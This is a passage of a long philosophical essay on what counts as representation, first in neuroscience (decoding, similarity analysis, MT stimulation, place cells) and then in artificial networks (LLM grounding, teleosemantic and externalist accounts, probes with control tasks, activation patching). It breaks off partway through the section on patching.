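A rat looking for food in a maze might have cells that respond to the texture of the walls. The cells' activity carries information about texture. That information is useful if texture matters to the rat, for example because it could climb out over a rough wall, and usable if it is in a format from which later cells could extract it. Even then, the rat may never act on it. Baker and colleagues sort concepts of representation into three levels. At level 1, any state that carries information is a representation; at level 2, the information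 must also be useful or usable; and at level 3, the system must use it.

| Question about an internal state | Pohl and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it carry information about the feature? | Sensitivity | Level 1 |
| Does the feature explain most of its variation? | Specificity | No separate category |
| Does it ignore other features? | Invariance | One kind of usable format (level 2) |
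| Does the information matter for the system's goals? | No separate category | Useful information (level 2) |
| Could later cells easily extract it? | Not a dimension, though some decoders test it | Usable format (level 2) |
| Do later processes depend on it? | Functionality | Actual use (level 3) |

Both frameworks distinguish information that is present from information that is used, and both treat interventions as the best evidence of use. They disagree about what the tests have in common. Pohl and colleagues think neuroscientists implicitly agree on what characterizes a representation, and that evidence for one accumulates as a field tests more of the dimensions. Baker and colleagues think the levels are different concepts for different kinds of research, and that level 3 isn't better than level 1. Suppose an experimenter can decode a feature from some cells but finds that stimulating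 them changes nothing. For Pohl and colleagues, important evidence is missing. Baker and colleagues can say that the cells represent the feature at level 2, but that nobody has shown they do so at level 3.

In 2024 Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their conference poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations, and which level they used in their publications. Some had a higher level in mind than they used in their publications, but nobody had a lower one. The poll was small and informal, but it is consistent with the suspicion that researchers often believe the brain uses a signal when they have shown only that the signal carries information.

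*Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) is an earlier analysis that is closer to philosophical theories of content. It requires that a representation correlate with its content, have a characteristic effect on behaviour, and serve a purpose. The purpose requirement is supposed to make error possible, as function does in teleosemantics. Pohl and colleagues don't include purpose among their dimensions. Baker and colleagues mention a history of selection only as something that some researchers at level 3 look for.

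### What a linear decoder can't read

The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but not in a form that a linear decoder can read. Two light detectors are enough to show how this can happen. Each gives 1 in the light and 0 in the dark, and there is an edge between them if exactly one of them is lit. The two responses together always reveal whether there is an edge. A linear decoder would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b that make its output positive when there is an edge and negative when there isn't:

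- For the two cases with an edge, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.
- For the two cases without an edge, b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0.

No weights can meet both conditions. One more stage of processing solves the problem. If one unit computes r₁ − r₂, another computes r₂ − r₁, and both replace negative results with zero, the sum of their outputs is 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise. The two units add no information about the edge, but they put the existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use. The visual system presumably does something similar on a much larger scale, since a linear decoder can read the category of an object from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, but not from the retina.

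Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, and others have suggested that an explicit representation must be linearly decodable, because a single neuron could then read it. But single neurons also compute non-linear functions of their inputs, and most receive signals from only a few of the cells that a decoder uses. Pohl and colleagues therefore want to find out by experiment how complex neural codes are, instead of assuming a limit in advance. Baker and colleagues point out that what counts as usable depends on the user. A person's own brain can clearly identify an object from the retina's signals, much as someone with the key can read an encrypted file.

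A decoder's score also depends on how good the decoder is. If a feature has one bit of uncertainty and the decoder leaves 0.6 bits on average, the sensitivity is at least 0.4, but a better decoder might show a higher value. One brain area may therefore score higher than another only because the decoder suits it better. Even a perfect score would show only that information is available in a convenient form, not that anything in the brain uses it.

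### Comparing patterns by their similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole patterns of activity without decoding any particular feature. The experimenter shows a set of stimuli, records the average response pattern for each, and calculates how much the two patterns in every pair differ. The most common measure of difference is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, but ordinary distance is easier to follow in a small example.

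Suppose two cells fire 10 and 2 spikes for one face, 9 and 3 for another face, and 2 and 10 for a house. The distance between the patterns for the two faces is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4, while the pattern for the house is about 11.3 from the first face's and 9.9 from the second's. In another animal, the corresponding cells might fire 2 and 10 spikes for the first face, 3 and 9 for the second, and 10 and 2 for the house. The cells respond differently, but the three distances are the same. Researchers can therefore use these distances to compare different people, different species, or a brain and an artificial network without matching their cells or units one by one.

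The table of distances also shows something about format, because the distances between all pairs of patterns are enough to predict how well a linear decoder could divide the stimuli into any two groups. Both pairs of cells, for example, keep the faces close together and far from the house, so a linear decoder could easily separate faces from houses. RSA is therefore another test of usability. It reveals little about specificity, because averaging over repeated presentations removes most of the variation that the stimulus doesn't explain. It also can't show whether the information is used, because the calculation doesn't involve any receiver. Two areas could have identical tables of distances even if the animal relied on only one of them.

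### Damaging and stimulating area MT

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments that tested more directly whether the brain uses a signal. The researchers trained monkeys to watch moving dots and report the direction of motion by looking at one of two lights. Only some of the dots moved together, while the others appeared at random positions. The fewer dots that had to move together for a monkey to be right on 82% of trials, the better it saw the motion.

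More than 90% of the neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond selectively to the direction of motion. To see whether their signals were good enough for the task, Newsome and colleagues recorded from single MT neurons while the monkeys performed it. They calculated how well an observer could do the task by comparing a neuron's spikes with those of an imaginary neuron that was identical but preferred the opposite direction. In one session, this observer needed 4.4% of the dots to move together, and the monkey needed 6.1%. MT had the necessary information, but this didn't show that the monkey used it.

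In another experiment, the researchers injected a toxin into MT on one side of the brain, usually destroying two or three square millimetres of cortex. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots to move together as before, but only in the half of its visual field opposite the injection. The damage didn't affect its ability to judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes. The monkey's motion perception recovered within a week, and partly recovered even in a monkey that had lost all of MT on one side, so other pathways must be able to take over some of MT's function.

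Newsome and colleagues note that such damage doesn't show what MT contributes. MT might provide only a steady background input that another area needs to judge the motion. Newsome, Salzman and Britten therefore stimulated MT. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in columns, so a weak current excites mainly neurons with similar preferences. On half of the trials, they passed 10 microamperes through an electrode while the dots were on the screen. On those trials, the monkeys more often chose the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. A steady background input would not explain why the change in the monkeys' choices depended on the neurons' preferred direction.

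But the effect varied a lot across MT. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, found one reason. Many MT neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. DeAngelis and Newsome stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys, choosing only sites with strong direction tuning and showing the dots at a depth to which the neurons responded well.

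In two of the monkeys, stimulation affected judgements of direction much less at sites with stronger depth tuning (r = −0.69 and −0.52). At one site with weak depth tuning, stimulation had the same effect as making an additional 38.7% of the dots move in the neurons' preferred direction, while at a site with strong depth tuning it had no significant effect. The third monkey showed no such relation, and stimulation often changed its judgements at both kinds of site. This monkey also saw the motion better than the other two without stimulation, possibly because it drew on more of MT.

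In 571 other recordings from MT, neurons with strong depth tuning were no less selective for direction than the rest. A decoder should therefore be able to read direction from sites with either strong or weak depth tuning, although two of the monkeys seem to have relied mainly on those with weak tuning. These monkeys may still have used the strongly tuned sites for other tasks. Earlier work had shown that stimulating such sites in one of them changed its judgements of depth. The experiments therefore support the claim that a particular animal uses a signal for a particular task, but not that a brain area is simply "used" or "unused".

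### The face area and place cells

The first evidence about faces concerned whether information is present. Brain scans in 1997 showed that the fusiform face area (FFA) responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, such as houses, whether the face is seen from the front or the side. Pohl and colleagues count this as evidence of sensitivity. They see only hints of specificity and invariance, because both depend on the scans not showing a difference.

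Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) found patterns that distinguished individual faces in the anterior inferotemporal cortex but not in the fusiform face area (FFA). The FFA may help to detect faces without distinguishing between them, though the scans could also have missed finer patterns there.

Baker and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence that people also use activity in the FFA. Electrical stimulation of the area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than the scans, because stimulation can show that the activity is enough to cause an experience, and damage shows that the ability depends on the area. However, both methods tend to affect a whole region, so they can't show which cells or patterns of activity are responsible for these effects.

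Experiments on place cells come closer to testing whether the brain uses a particular piece of information. Pohl and colleagues describe work by De Lavilléon and coworkers (2015), who gave sleeping mice rewarding brain stimulation whenever a cell for a certain location fired. After waking, the mice went to that location. Robinson and coworkers (2020) stimulated cells for places where mice had previously received a reward or started a run, and the mice behaved as if they were there when they were somewhere else. In both experiments, researchers had used recordings to link the cells to locations, and the animals' behaviour matched those links. This is good evidence that the mice used the location information that an observer could read from the cells.

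### Patterns that depend on success

Experimenters can rarely stimulate cells inside a healthy person's brain, but they can compare brain activity on successful and unsuccessful trials. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) did this in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They compared the patterns that different categories of objects produced in the retinotopic cortex, which contains early visual areas laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects. Both regions contained information about the category, but only the lateral occipital cortex showed a stronger pattern when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake.

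*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* discusses this study as an attempt to distinguish between information that an experimenter can extract and information that the rest of the cortex receives. The comparison links the lateral occipital pattern to performance, but another factor, such as attention, might have improved both.

The result for the retinotopic cortex is even less conclusive. If the lateral occipital cortex gets its information from there, and people make mistakes when the signal deteriorates on the way, the retinotopic pattern would be equally strong on correct and incorrect trials, even though people need it on both. The study therefore supports the claim that the two patterns relate differently to success, but not the claim that the brain ignores one of them.

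The location of the link also depends on what experimenters compare. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* reports that Williams and colleagues found it in one part of the lateral occipital complex (LO) but not in another (pFs). The paper's own later experiment found the opposite when it compared brain patterns with how similar people judged shapes to be. Its stimuli differed less from one another than the categories that Williams and colleagues used, so people may rely on different parts of the complex for coarse and fine distinctions.

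### From decoding to representation

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false, because what a researcher can decode is a poor guide to the content of neural representations. They suggest ways to better justify inferences from decoding to representation, rather than abandoning decoding.

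Baker and colleagues think it is reasonable, though not always justified, to assume that a brain probably uses information that is relevant and easy to decode. It would also be odd for a brain to make object categories linearly decodable if nothing benefited from it. This argument makes it plausible that the brain uses the information for something, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain uses it for a particular task, as DeAngelis and Newsome's two monkeys show. It also does not show whether the animal uses the feature that the experimenter decoded or another feature that usually occurs with it.

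A decoder can succeed even when the experimenter is wrong about the format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded binary representations of numbers from the numbers' decimal features. A system that stores five as 101 does not use decimal digits, but a model based on them can still learn to predict the system's states, because every decimal number has exactly one binary counterpart. Someone who didn't know how the system worked might conclude from the model's success that the system stored decimals.

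*Representation Biases* cites several other cases in which neuroscientific methods gave unexpected results on systems that people already understood. In perhaps the best-known study of this kind, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied such methods in 2017 to a simulated microprocessor running three old video games. They could record from every transistor and already knew how the chip worked. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

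Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of the games, because the missing transistor performed a simple operation that this game needed and the others didn't. A researcher could mistake such a transistor for one specialised for that game, so interventions can mislead as well as correlations. Parts of a brain may be more specialised than transistors, but researchers can't simply assume that they are.

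### What a successful intervention leaves open

The first version of Baker, Lansdell and Kording's analysis, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), included a fourth criterion, exclusivity. Activity that correlates with a feature and affects the relevant behaviour might still represent something more general or more specific, be part of a larger representation, or only pass on a signal. Researchers should therefore also describe the mechanism and rule out other activity that could play the same role. If either of two parallel groups of cells can produce the behaviour alone, neither is "the" representation by this criterion.

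Requiring a mechanism seems right, but requiring exclusivity may be too strict. A traveller with two copies of a map has two representations of the city, even though losing one copy would make no difference. Redundancy mainly makes experiments harder to interpret. If an animal performs normally after an experimenter silences one group of cells, that group may not have contributed to the behaviour, or another group may have taken over.

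Even knowing everything the activity causes may leave more than one possibility for what it represents. When stimulating MT makes a monkey report upward motion by choosing the upper light, the neurons might represent that the dots are moving up, that their image is moving in a certain direction across the retina, or that the upper light is the one to choose. Moving the lights would show whether the stimulation biases the monkey toward a direction of motion or toward the position of a light. Having the monkey follow a moving target with its eyes would separate motion across the retina from motion in the world.

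More detailed predictions can narrow the choice further. Pohl and colleagues suggest looking for the rule by which the brain reads a neural response, and testing it on single trials. Suppose a bar leans 30 degrees, but the neural response on that trial corresponds to 25 degrees under the rule, and the monkey reports 25. This would be good evidence that the monkey relied on the value in the neural response, even though that value was inaccurate. But if the monkey always holds its head upright, we can't tell from the result whether the value refers to the bar's tilt in the world or on the retina.

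Changing the brain can also affect behaviour in ways that don't depend on what the cells represent. Baker and colleagues note that a stroke could change how a frog catches prey, and so could stimulating exactly the cells that normally respond to a worm. Only the stimulation seems to work by making the frog act as if a worm were there. To tell these two kinds of effect apart, a researcher needs an idea of what the cells are supposed to do.

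Baker, Lansdell and Kording think ideas about what a neural system is for already guide most experiments, because they influence which features researchers choose to vary. In the worm *C. elegans*, which finds its way by following chemicals, only a few purposes are plausible, and researchers largely agree on them. They disagree more about the primary visual cortex. Some think its function is to respond to natural scenes with as few active cells as possible, perhaps to save energy. An experimenter can stimulate an area to measure what it contributes to a task, but this does not establish whether the task is the area's purpose.

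## Who observes and who uses the states of an artificial network

Neuroscientists have to work out what a brain area is for, and they don't always agree. People who train an artificial network choose its task themselves and write it down as a formula. That may not make it easier to say what the network's internal states represent, because it isn't obvious that labelling photographs matters to anything inside a computer the way catching flies matters to a frog.

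### The researcher and the unit

The observer's perspective is the easiest to transfer to artificial networks. The observer is a researcher who compares the network's activations with labelled inputs, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, point out that AI researchers have full access to the data their network receives, can inspect and change any weight or activation, and can quickly build a new network to test an idea. On the least demanding of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish, a hidden layer's activations represent the network's input simply because they depend on it.

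The researcher can also repeat a trial exactly, because a trained network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. A brain is never in the same state twice, so neuroscientists have to compare averages over many trials. With a network, a researcher can run an input twice, change one activation from 0.8 to 0 the second time, and attribute any difference in the output beyond rounding to that change.

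Full access to a network isn't enough for a researcher to know what its states are about. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank customer, Lucie, to whom a network called SmartCredit has given a credit score of 550. The network has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and the bank can show her every number in it. She points to a unit in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that output means about her. The bank can't answer. It knows what 550 means because it knows what the network was for, not because it can see the weights.

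A unit's perspective is the closest equivalent to a neuron's. Just as a neuron receives only transmitter, a unit receives only activations, so it responds to an input of 0.5 in the same way whether the value came from a picture of a cat or a researcher typed it in. A whole layer receives more inputs, but they are all activations too.

In other respects, a unit is less like a cell than the diagrams suggest. Townsend (2023) notes in *Representation in Neural Networks* that a unit's activation can model the average firing rate of one neuron or of a whole population. In the convolutional networks that researchers often use for images, many units in a layer share one set of weights and apply it to different parts of the picture. A unit also doesn't have to keep itself alive. Training changes its weights to reduce the network's overall error, which is at most loosely similar to a reward, and afterwards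 its response to given inputs is fixed. It therefore meets Cao's conditions of competence and flexibility even less well than a neuron does.

### Candidates for the organism

Baker and colleagues count any system with basic goals and actions as an agent, including a rat and a self-driving car. But programs often lack the clear boundaries that a rat has. Cappelen and Dever point out that programs easily split into smaller programs and combine into larger ones, which makes it harder to say what has the content.

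Large language models are networks trained on huge amounts of text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training can give such a model's internal states content about the world. In a later post about the article, they ask what has this content when the model is part of a system with a memory, a search tool and the ability to run code. It could be the model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

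Suppose a booking program uses a language model to read a railway's website, and stores "seat 14 is free" in a file. An hour later, after someone else has taken the seat, the program reads the file and tries to book seat 14. Nothing in the model's weights concerns that seat, and the activations from reading the website are gone. If anything misrepresents the seat, it is the file or the system that relies on the file.

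The choice of system also affects what counts as success and whether the system can detect an error:

| | Image classifier | Model that only continues text | Agent that acts and gets feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The pixels of a picture | The text so far | Instructions, observations and the results of its actions |
| Success | The output matches the label | The word that comes next had a high probability | The action has the intended result |
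| Whose success | The people who chose the labels | The people who train or use the model | Usually the users; the system's own only if it depends on the result |
| Error detectable from inside | No | Only a conflict with later text | Yes, if a result conflicts with a prediction |

An image classifier gives each possible category a probability. A common formula for its error during training is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. If p is 0.9, the error is about 0.11, and if p is 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error small. After training, there are no more labels, so a classifier that processes each picture once has nothing to compare its answer with.

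Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, discusses the well-known case of a network that classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. This raises the disjunction problem again, because the output would be true if it meant "gibbon or altered panda". Poldrack answers that we know exactly what the network was trained to do, which was to minimise classification errors, and by that standard the output is clearly wrong.

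Having this formula is an advantage, because we have none for the frog. But the formula compares the output with a label, not with the animal in the picture. If the people who labelled the pictures had mistaken some langurs for gibbons, training would have rewarded the same mistake in the network. The formula also sets no target for the units between input and output. A unit that responds to long arms and one that responds to forest backgrounds could both reduce the error, and the formula doesn't specify what either represents.

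A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, treating each name as one token. By the same formula, its error is 0.51 if the training text continues with "Canberra" and 1.20 if the writer mistakenly put "Sydney". Training on the mistaken text makes "Sydney" more likely, because the error measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If the model processes more of the text, its later activations may reflect a mismatch between its prediction and the token that followed, but it is still only comparing its prediction with text.

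An agent's own actions affect what it receives next. If a programming agent changes some code, predicts that a test will pass, and then gets a failure message, the prediction conflicts with the result without any help from an observer. This comes much closer to meeting Bickhard's requirement that a system can detect its own errors. However, the working code is useful to whoever asked for it, and the agent's survival doesn't depend on whether the test passes.

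### Training as a source of function

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters after another without finding out what any of them refers to. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but the same question arises if they learn only from text.

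The article distinguishes five things called "grounding" and concludes that the vector grounding problem concerns only one of them, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it refers to. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for this connection from teleosemantics. The internal state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

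Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about dogs partly because there are dogs, so text carries information about dogs. Humans also rely on text in this way when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training as a form of selection, because it preserves internal states that help the network succeed. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it performs by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a later stage in which people compare pairs of answers and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. If these people always prefer the more accurate answer, they will choose "Canberra" however many texts contain "Sydney". Success then depends on which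 city is Australia's capital, and training preserves internal states that carry information about this, although the model can still make mistakes, as a frog can.

A second, more tentative argument concerns text prediction alone. The same situation can be described in many ways. If ten situations could each be described in 1,000 ways, a model could memorise all 10,000 descriptions, or it could track which situation the text is about and learn general rules for wording. Tracking the situation needs far less storage, so training favours it. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this argument most plausible for board games with fixed rules, and cite a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. They expect it to hold for ordinary text only in limited areas.

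The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and doesn't explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions, since a simple animal can have states with content and an impressive system might have none.

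They also accept the equivalent of the Swampman result for artificial networks. If the random starting weights of an untrained network happened to be identical to those of a trained language model, this "Swamp LLM" would give the same answers, but its states would have no content. Similarly, if text prediction alone happened to give one model the same weights that another reached through preference tuning, the first model would lack any content that depends on the tuning. Two networks with identical weights could therefore differ in content, and no experiment on the networks themselves could reveal the difference.

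The account also implies that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the results never change the language model, so its states gain no new functions from the robot's body. By contrast, developers trained the robot model RT-2 to turn images and instructions into successful actions, so its states plausibly gained functions that concern physical objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, represents anything beyond what the matching requires. This doubt seems hard to reconcile with their argument about text prediction, because a state that tracks dogs would help match many different pictures and captions, much as a state that tracks the board helps predict moves.

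### Borrowed success

Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replied that a language model's words are grounded for us but not for the model. A blind person can learn about colours from what sighted people say, but only because that person has already connected enough other words with things. According to Harnad, about 1,000 such words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but those 1,000 can't themselves be learned from definitions. An autonomous robot that learned to recognise and handle the things its words refer to might have grounded words, but a model with only text can't. Harnad requires words to mean something to the model itself, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that models know what their words mean, so the two sides are partly answering different questions.

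Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects more directly to extending teleosemantics from animals to language models. The theory became credible as an account of animals that evolved to feed and flee, but training selects language models for producing adequate language. Their connection with the world comes from the people who rate their answers. The Australian example supports this objection, because a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital will favor the false answer, whereas a fly nourishes a frog regardless of what anyone believes.

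But selection by people can create functions. If breeders keep the dogs that bark at strangers, the barking plausibly has the function of signalling strangers, even though the breeders did the selecting and sometimes made mistakes. Some training also does not depend on anyone's opinion, as when a robot is trained on whether it grips a cup or drops it. Cojocariu's objection is therefore strongest for a chatbot that learned only from text and ratings.

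In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak raised the opposite worry, that their standard is too easy to meet. Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers, such as those that regulate temperature, to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such states have content, since they don't think content requires a mind. That would keep their theory consistent, but it would make the claim about language models less remarkable.

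*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes to base an AI system's functions on its present use instead of its training history. It defines a "deployment function" as whatever people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it contributes to the system's deployment function, even if nobody knows about the component. Roman builders, for example, did not know that certain minerals made their concrete resist seawater, but on this view the minerals had the function of forming the structures that made it resistant.

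Basing content on a network's current use allows for errors, and it suits researchers who want to know why a network fails at its current job. It also seems to give the Swamp LLM content as soon as someone uses it. The drawback is that content can change when the use does. If one company uses a network to detect smiles and another uses an identical copy to detect satisfied customers, the same activation could represent a smile in one and satisfaction in the other. An outside researcher could still be wrong about either, so observers don't invent this content. But the success that determines it is entirely the users' success.

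### Links to a community

Cappelen and Dever think researchers are wrong to look for content only in a network's computations. A banknote's value depends on how people use it, so examining its fibres can't explain why it is valuable. Content externalism similarly holds that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings, their history and the community whose language they speak. SmartCredit's developers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and the bank uses its output as a credit score. With a different training set, the same initial network could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation.

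Existing externalist theories were made for humans, and some rely on facts that have no direct counterpart in a network, such as the dangers our ancestors faced. Cappelen and Dever therefore want to generalise them, and propose choosing the theory of content that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. Our interests thus help to select the theory, but the network's history and surroundings then determine what its states are about.

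Externalism explains the meaning of the final score, 550, better than that of 13,483, the output of a unit in the middle of the network. The bank's customers and employees use the score, but no community uses the unit's output. Any link between that unit and the world runs through the rest of the network, so finding it requires the computational details. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal states may help determine content. They also describe AI systems as largely single-purpose tools, but people now use general language models for almost everything, which makes a system's role in our lives a weaker guide to its content.

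*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that a link with a community is enough to give even a model's outputs meaning. It argues that because an expression can have several meanings, the speaker's intentions must determine which one applies, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. An externalist can answer that a community's use of "bank" gives the word its possible meanings, and that the surrounding text often selects one. We learn little from either argument about the activations that produced the word.

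Those activations may not match any human word. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider the possibility that AI systems have contents unlike ours, and hold that what determines those contents will also be alien to some extent. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take the possibility of alien contents seriously, because a network might track features that help it predict text but that people have never had a reason to name.

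### Structure in the world

Poldrack defends representation in networks on different grounds. His example is a photograph of a cat with about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey. Two pixels alone allow 65,536 combinations, and the whole picture allows 256 to the power of about 1.5 million. No system could learn the right answer for each possible picture separately. Networks with only tens of millions of adjustable numbers can recognise objects because natural pictures have structure. For instance, nearby pixels tend to belong together, and a cat remains a cat when it moves a little to one side.

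Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. He also cites experiments in which early layers of image networks best predicted activity in monkeys' early visual areas, and later layers best predicted activity in later areas, although the researchers had not trained the networks on brain data. According to Poldrack, this shared structure separates representations from mere receptors, such as the cells in the pancreas that respond to blood sugar.

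The argument shows convincingly that a successful network has to exploit regularities, but it is less clear that the network has to represent them. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the picture because its designers built this in before training, so no activation needs to represent the fact that objects can move.

A network can also perform well without its internal relations matching those that people notice. Townsend trained many small networks and compared how they arranged their categories. The networks that classified colours arranged them in ways that consistently matched human judgements of similarity. In the networks that classified faces, the relations between categories could differ from one network to another and didn't always reflect which faces people would regard as similar. If structure determines content, the face networks' states may therefore differ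 in content even when their answers agree.

### Systems without needs

Brette and Bickhard would probably think all of these accounts attribute content to networks too readily. Brette objects that the coding metaphor defines correctness by an external reference. He prefers theories such as Bickhard's, in which the standard comes from the organism's own activity. A classifier's standard is external because someone else supplies the labels. On this view, a network that has nothing to maintain and can't discover its mistakes has no content of its own, however well an observer can decode it.

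Brette found some support among AI researchers. Santoro and colleagues argue that thinking about codes isn't enough to build an intelligent agent, because the agent's decisions determine which data it learns from. Their example of progress is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Its developers specified its goal, how it interacted with the game, how it planned and how it learned, and none of this depended fundamentally on ideas about neural codes. Santoro and colleagues conclude that studying control, optimisation and learning has produced richer insights than studying particular representations. Brette cites this as evidence that recent progress in AI has generally ignored coding.

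The evidence supports a claim about engineering better than one about representation, because engineers can build a working network without studying its representations even if it has them. Santoro and colleagues call the coding framework insufficient, not useless, and accept that researchers can learn from analysing a network's representations after training. They mention networks that learned to navigate and developed units resembling grid cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations. They also think interacting with a world that responds to its decisions can ground an agent's representations, and they don't say that the agent must be alive.

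*Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests how a machine could have a standard of its own. Some devices compensate for disturbances and so keep their states connected to the same thing. According to the essay, this stable connection defines what it means for such a device to be broken or deceived, even if nobody explicitly intended that connection.

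A robot that must find its own charging station would go a step further. If it predicts that the station is to its left but finds a wall, it can detect the error, and if it never corrects the error, its battery runs out. Success would then partly serve the robot itself, although people built it and chose its task. A language model's weights, by contrast, remain unchanged on disk whether its last answer was true or false.

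## What probes and interventions show about artificial networks

Consider a small network with one input, x, two hidden units and one output. Both hidden units copy the input, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x, but the output weights are 1 and 0:

y = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

If x is 3, both hidden units have an activation of 3, and so does the output. A researcher who trains a probe on either unit can read x from it without error. Setting the first unit to zero changes the output to 0, but setting the second to zero leaves the output at 3.

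From the observer's perspective, both units represent x equally well. From the organism's perspective, here that of the whole network, only the first unit could represent x, because the second has no effect on what the network does. The neuron's perspective is that of the output unit, which receives 3 from the first unit and always 0 from the second, whatever x stands for.

Larger networks also contain information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested language-processing models on data in which a linguistic property did not help with the task. Probes could still reliably recover the property from the models' activations.

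### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation vector of one layer. A researcher labels many examples with the property, trains the probe on them and scores it on new ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probing is best understood as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. On that view, a probe tests for a concept chosen by the observer.

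A powerful probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and compared the scores:

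selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have achieved much of its score on the real task by memorising words.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which helps a probe to memorise.

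*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that researchers who want to measure information should use whichever probe extracts the most, rather than follow the usual preference for simple probes. It estimates that the language model BERT carried at most 12% more information about the grammatical relations between words than a control that represented each word without its context. Measuring the amount of information differs from measuring selectivity, which is mainly about how easily a probe can extract that information.

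*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of current methods, still presents control tasks as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This is misleading if it suggests that the network uses the property. The two hidden units in the example have identical activations, so any probe and any control task would give them identical scores.

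### Patching and steering

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another run of the same network and measures how the output changes. Suppose x is 3 in one run and 7 in the other. Copying the first unit's 7 into the run where x is 3 changes the output from 3 to 7, while copying the second unit's 7 leaves the output at 3.

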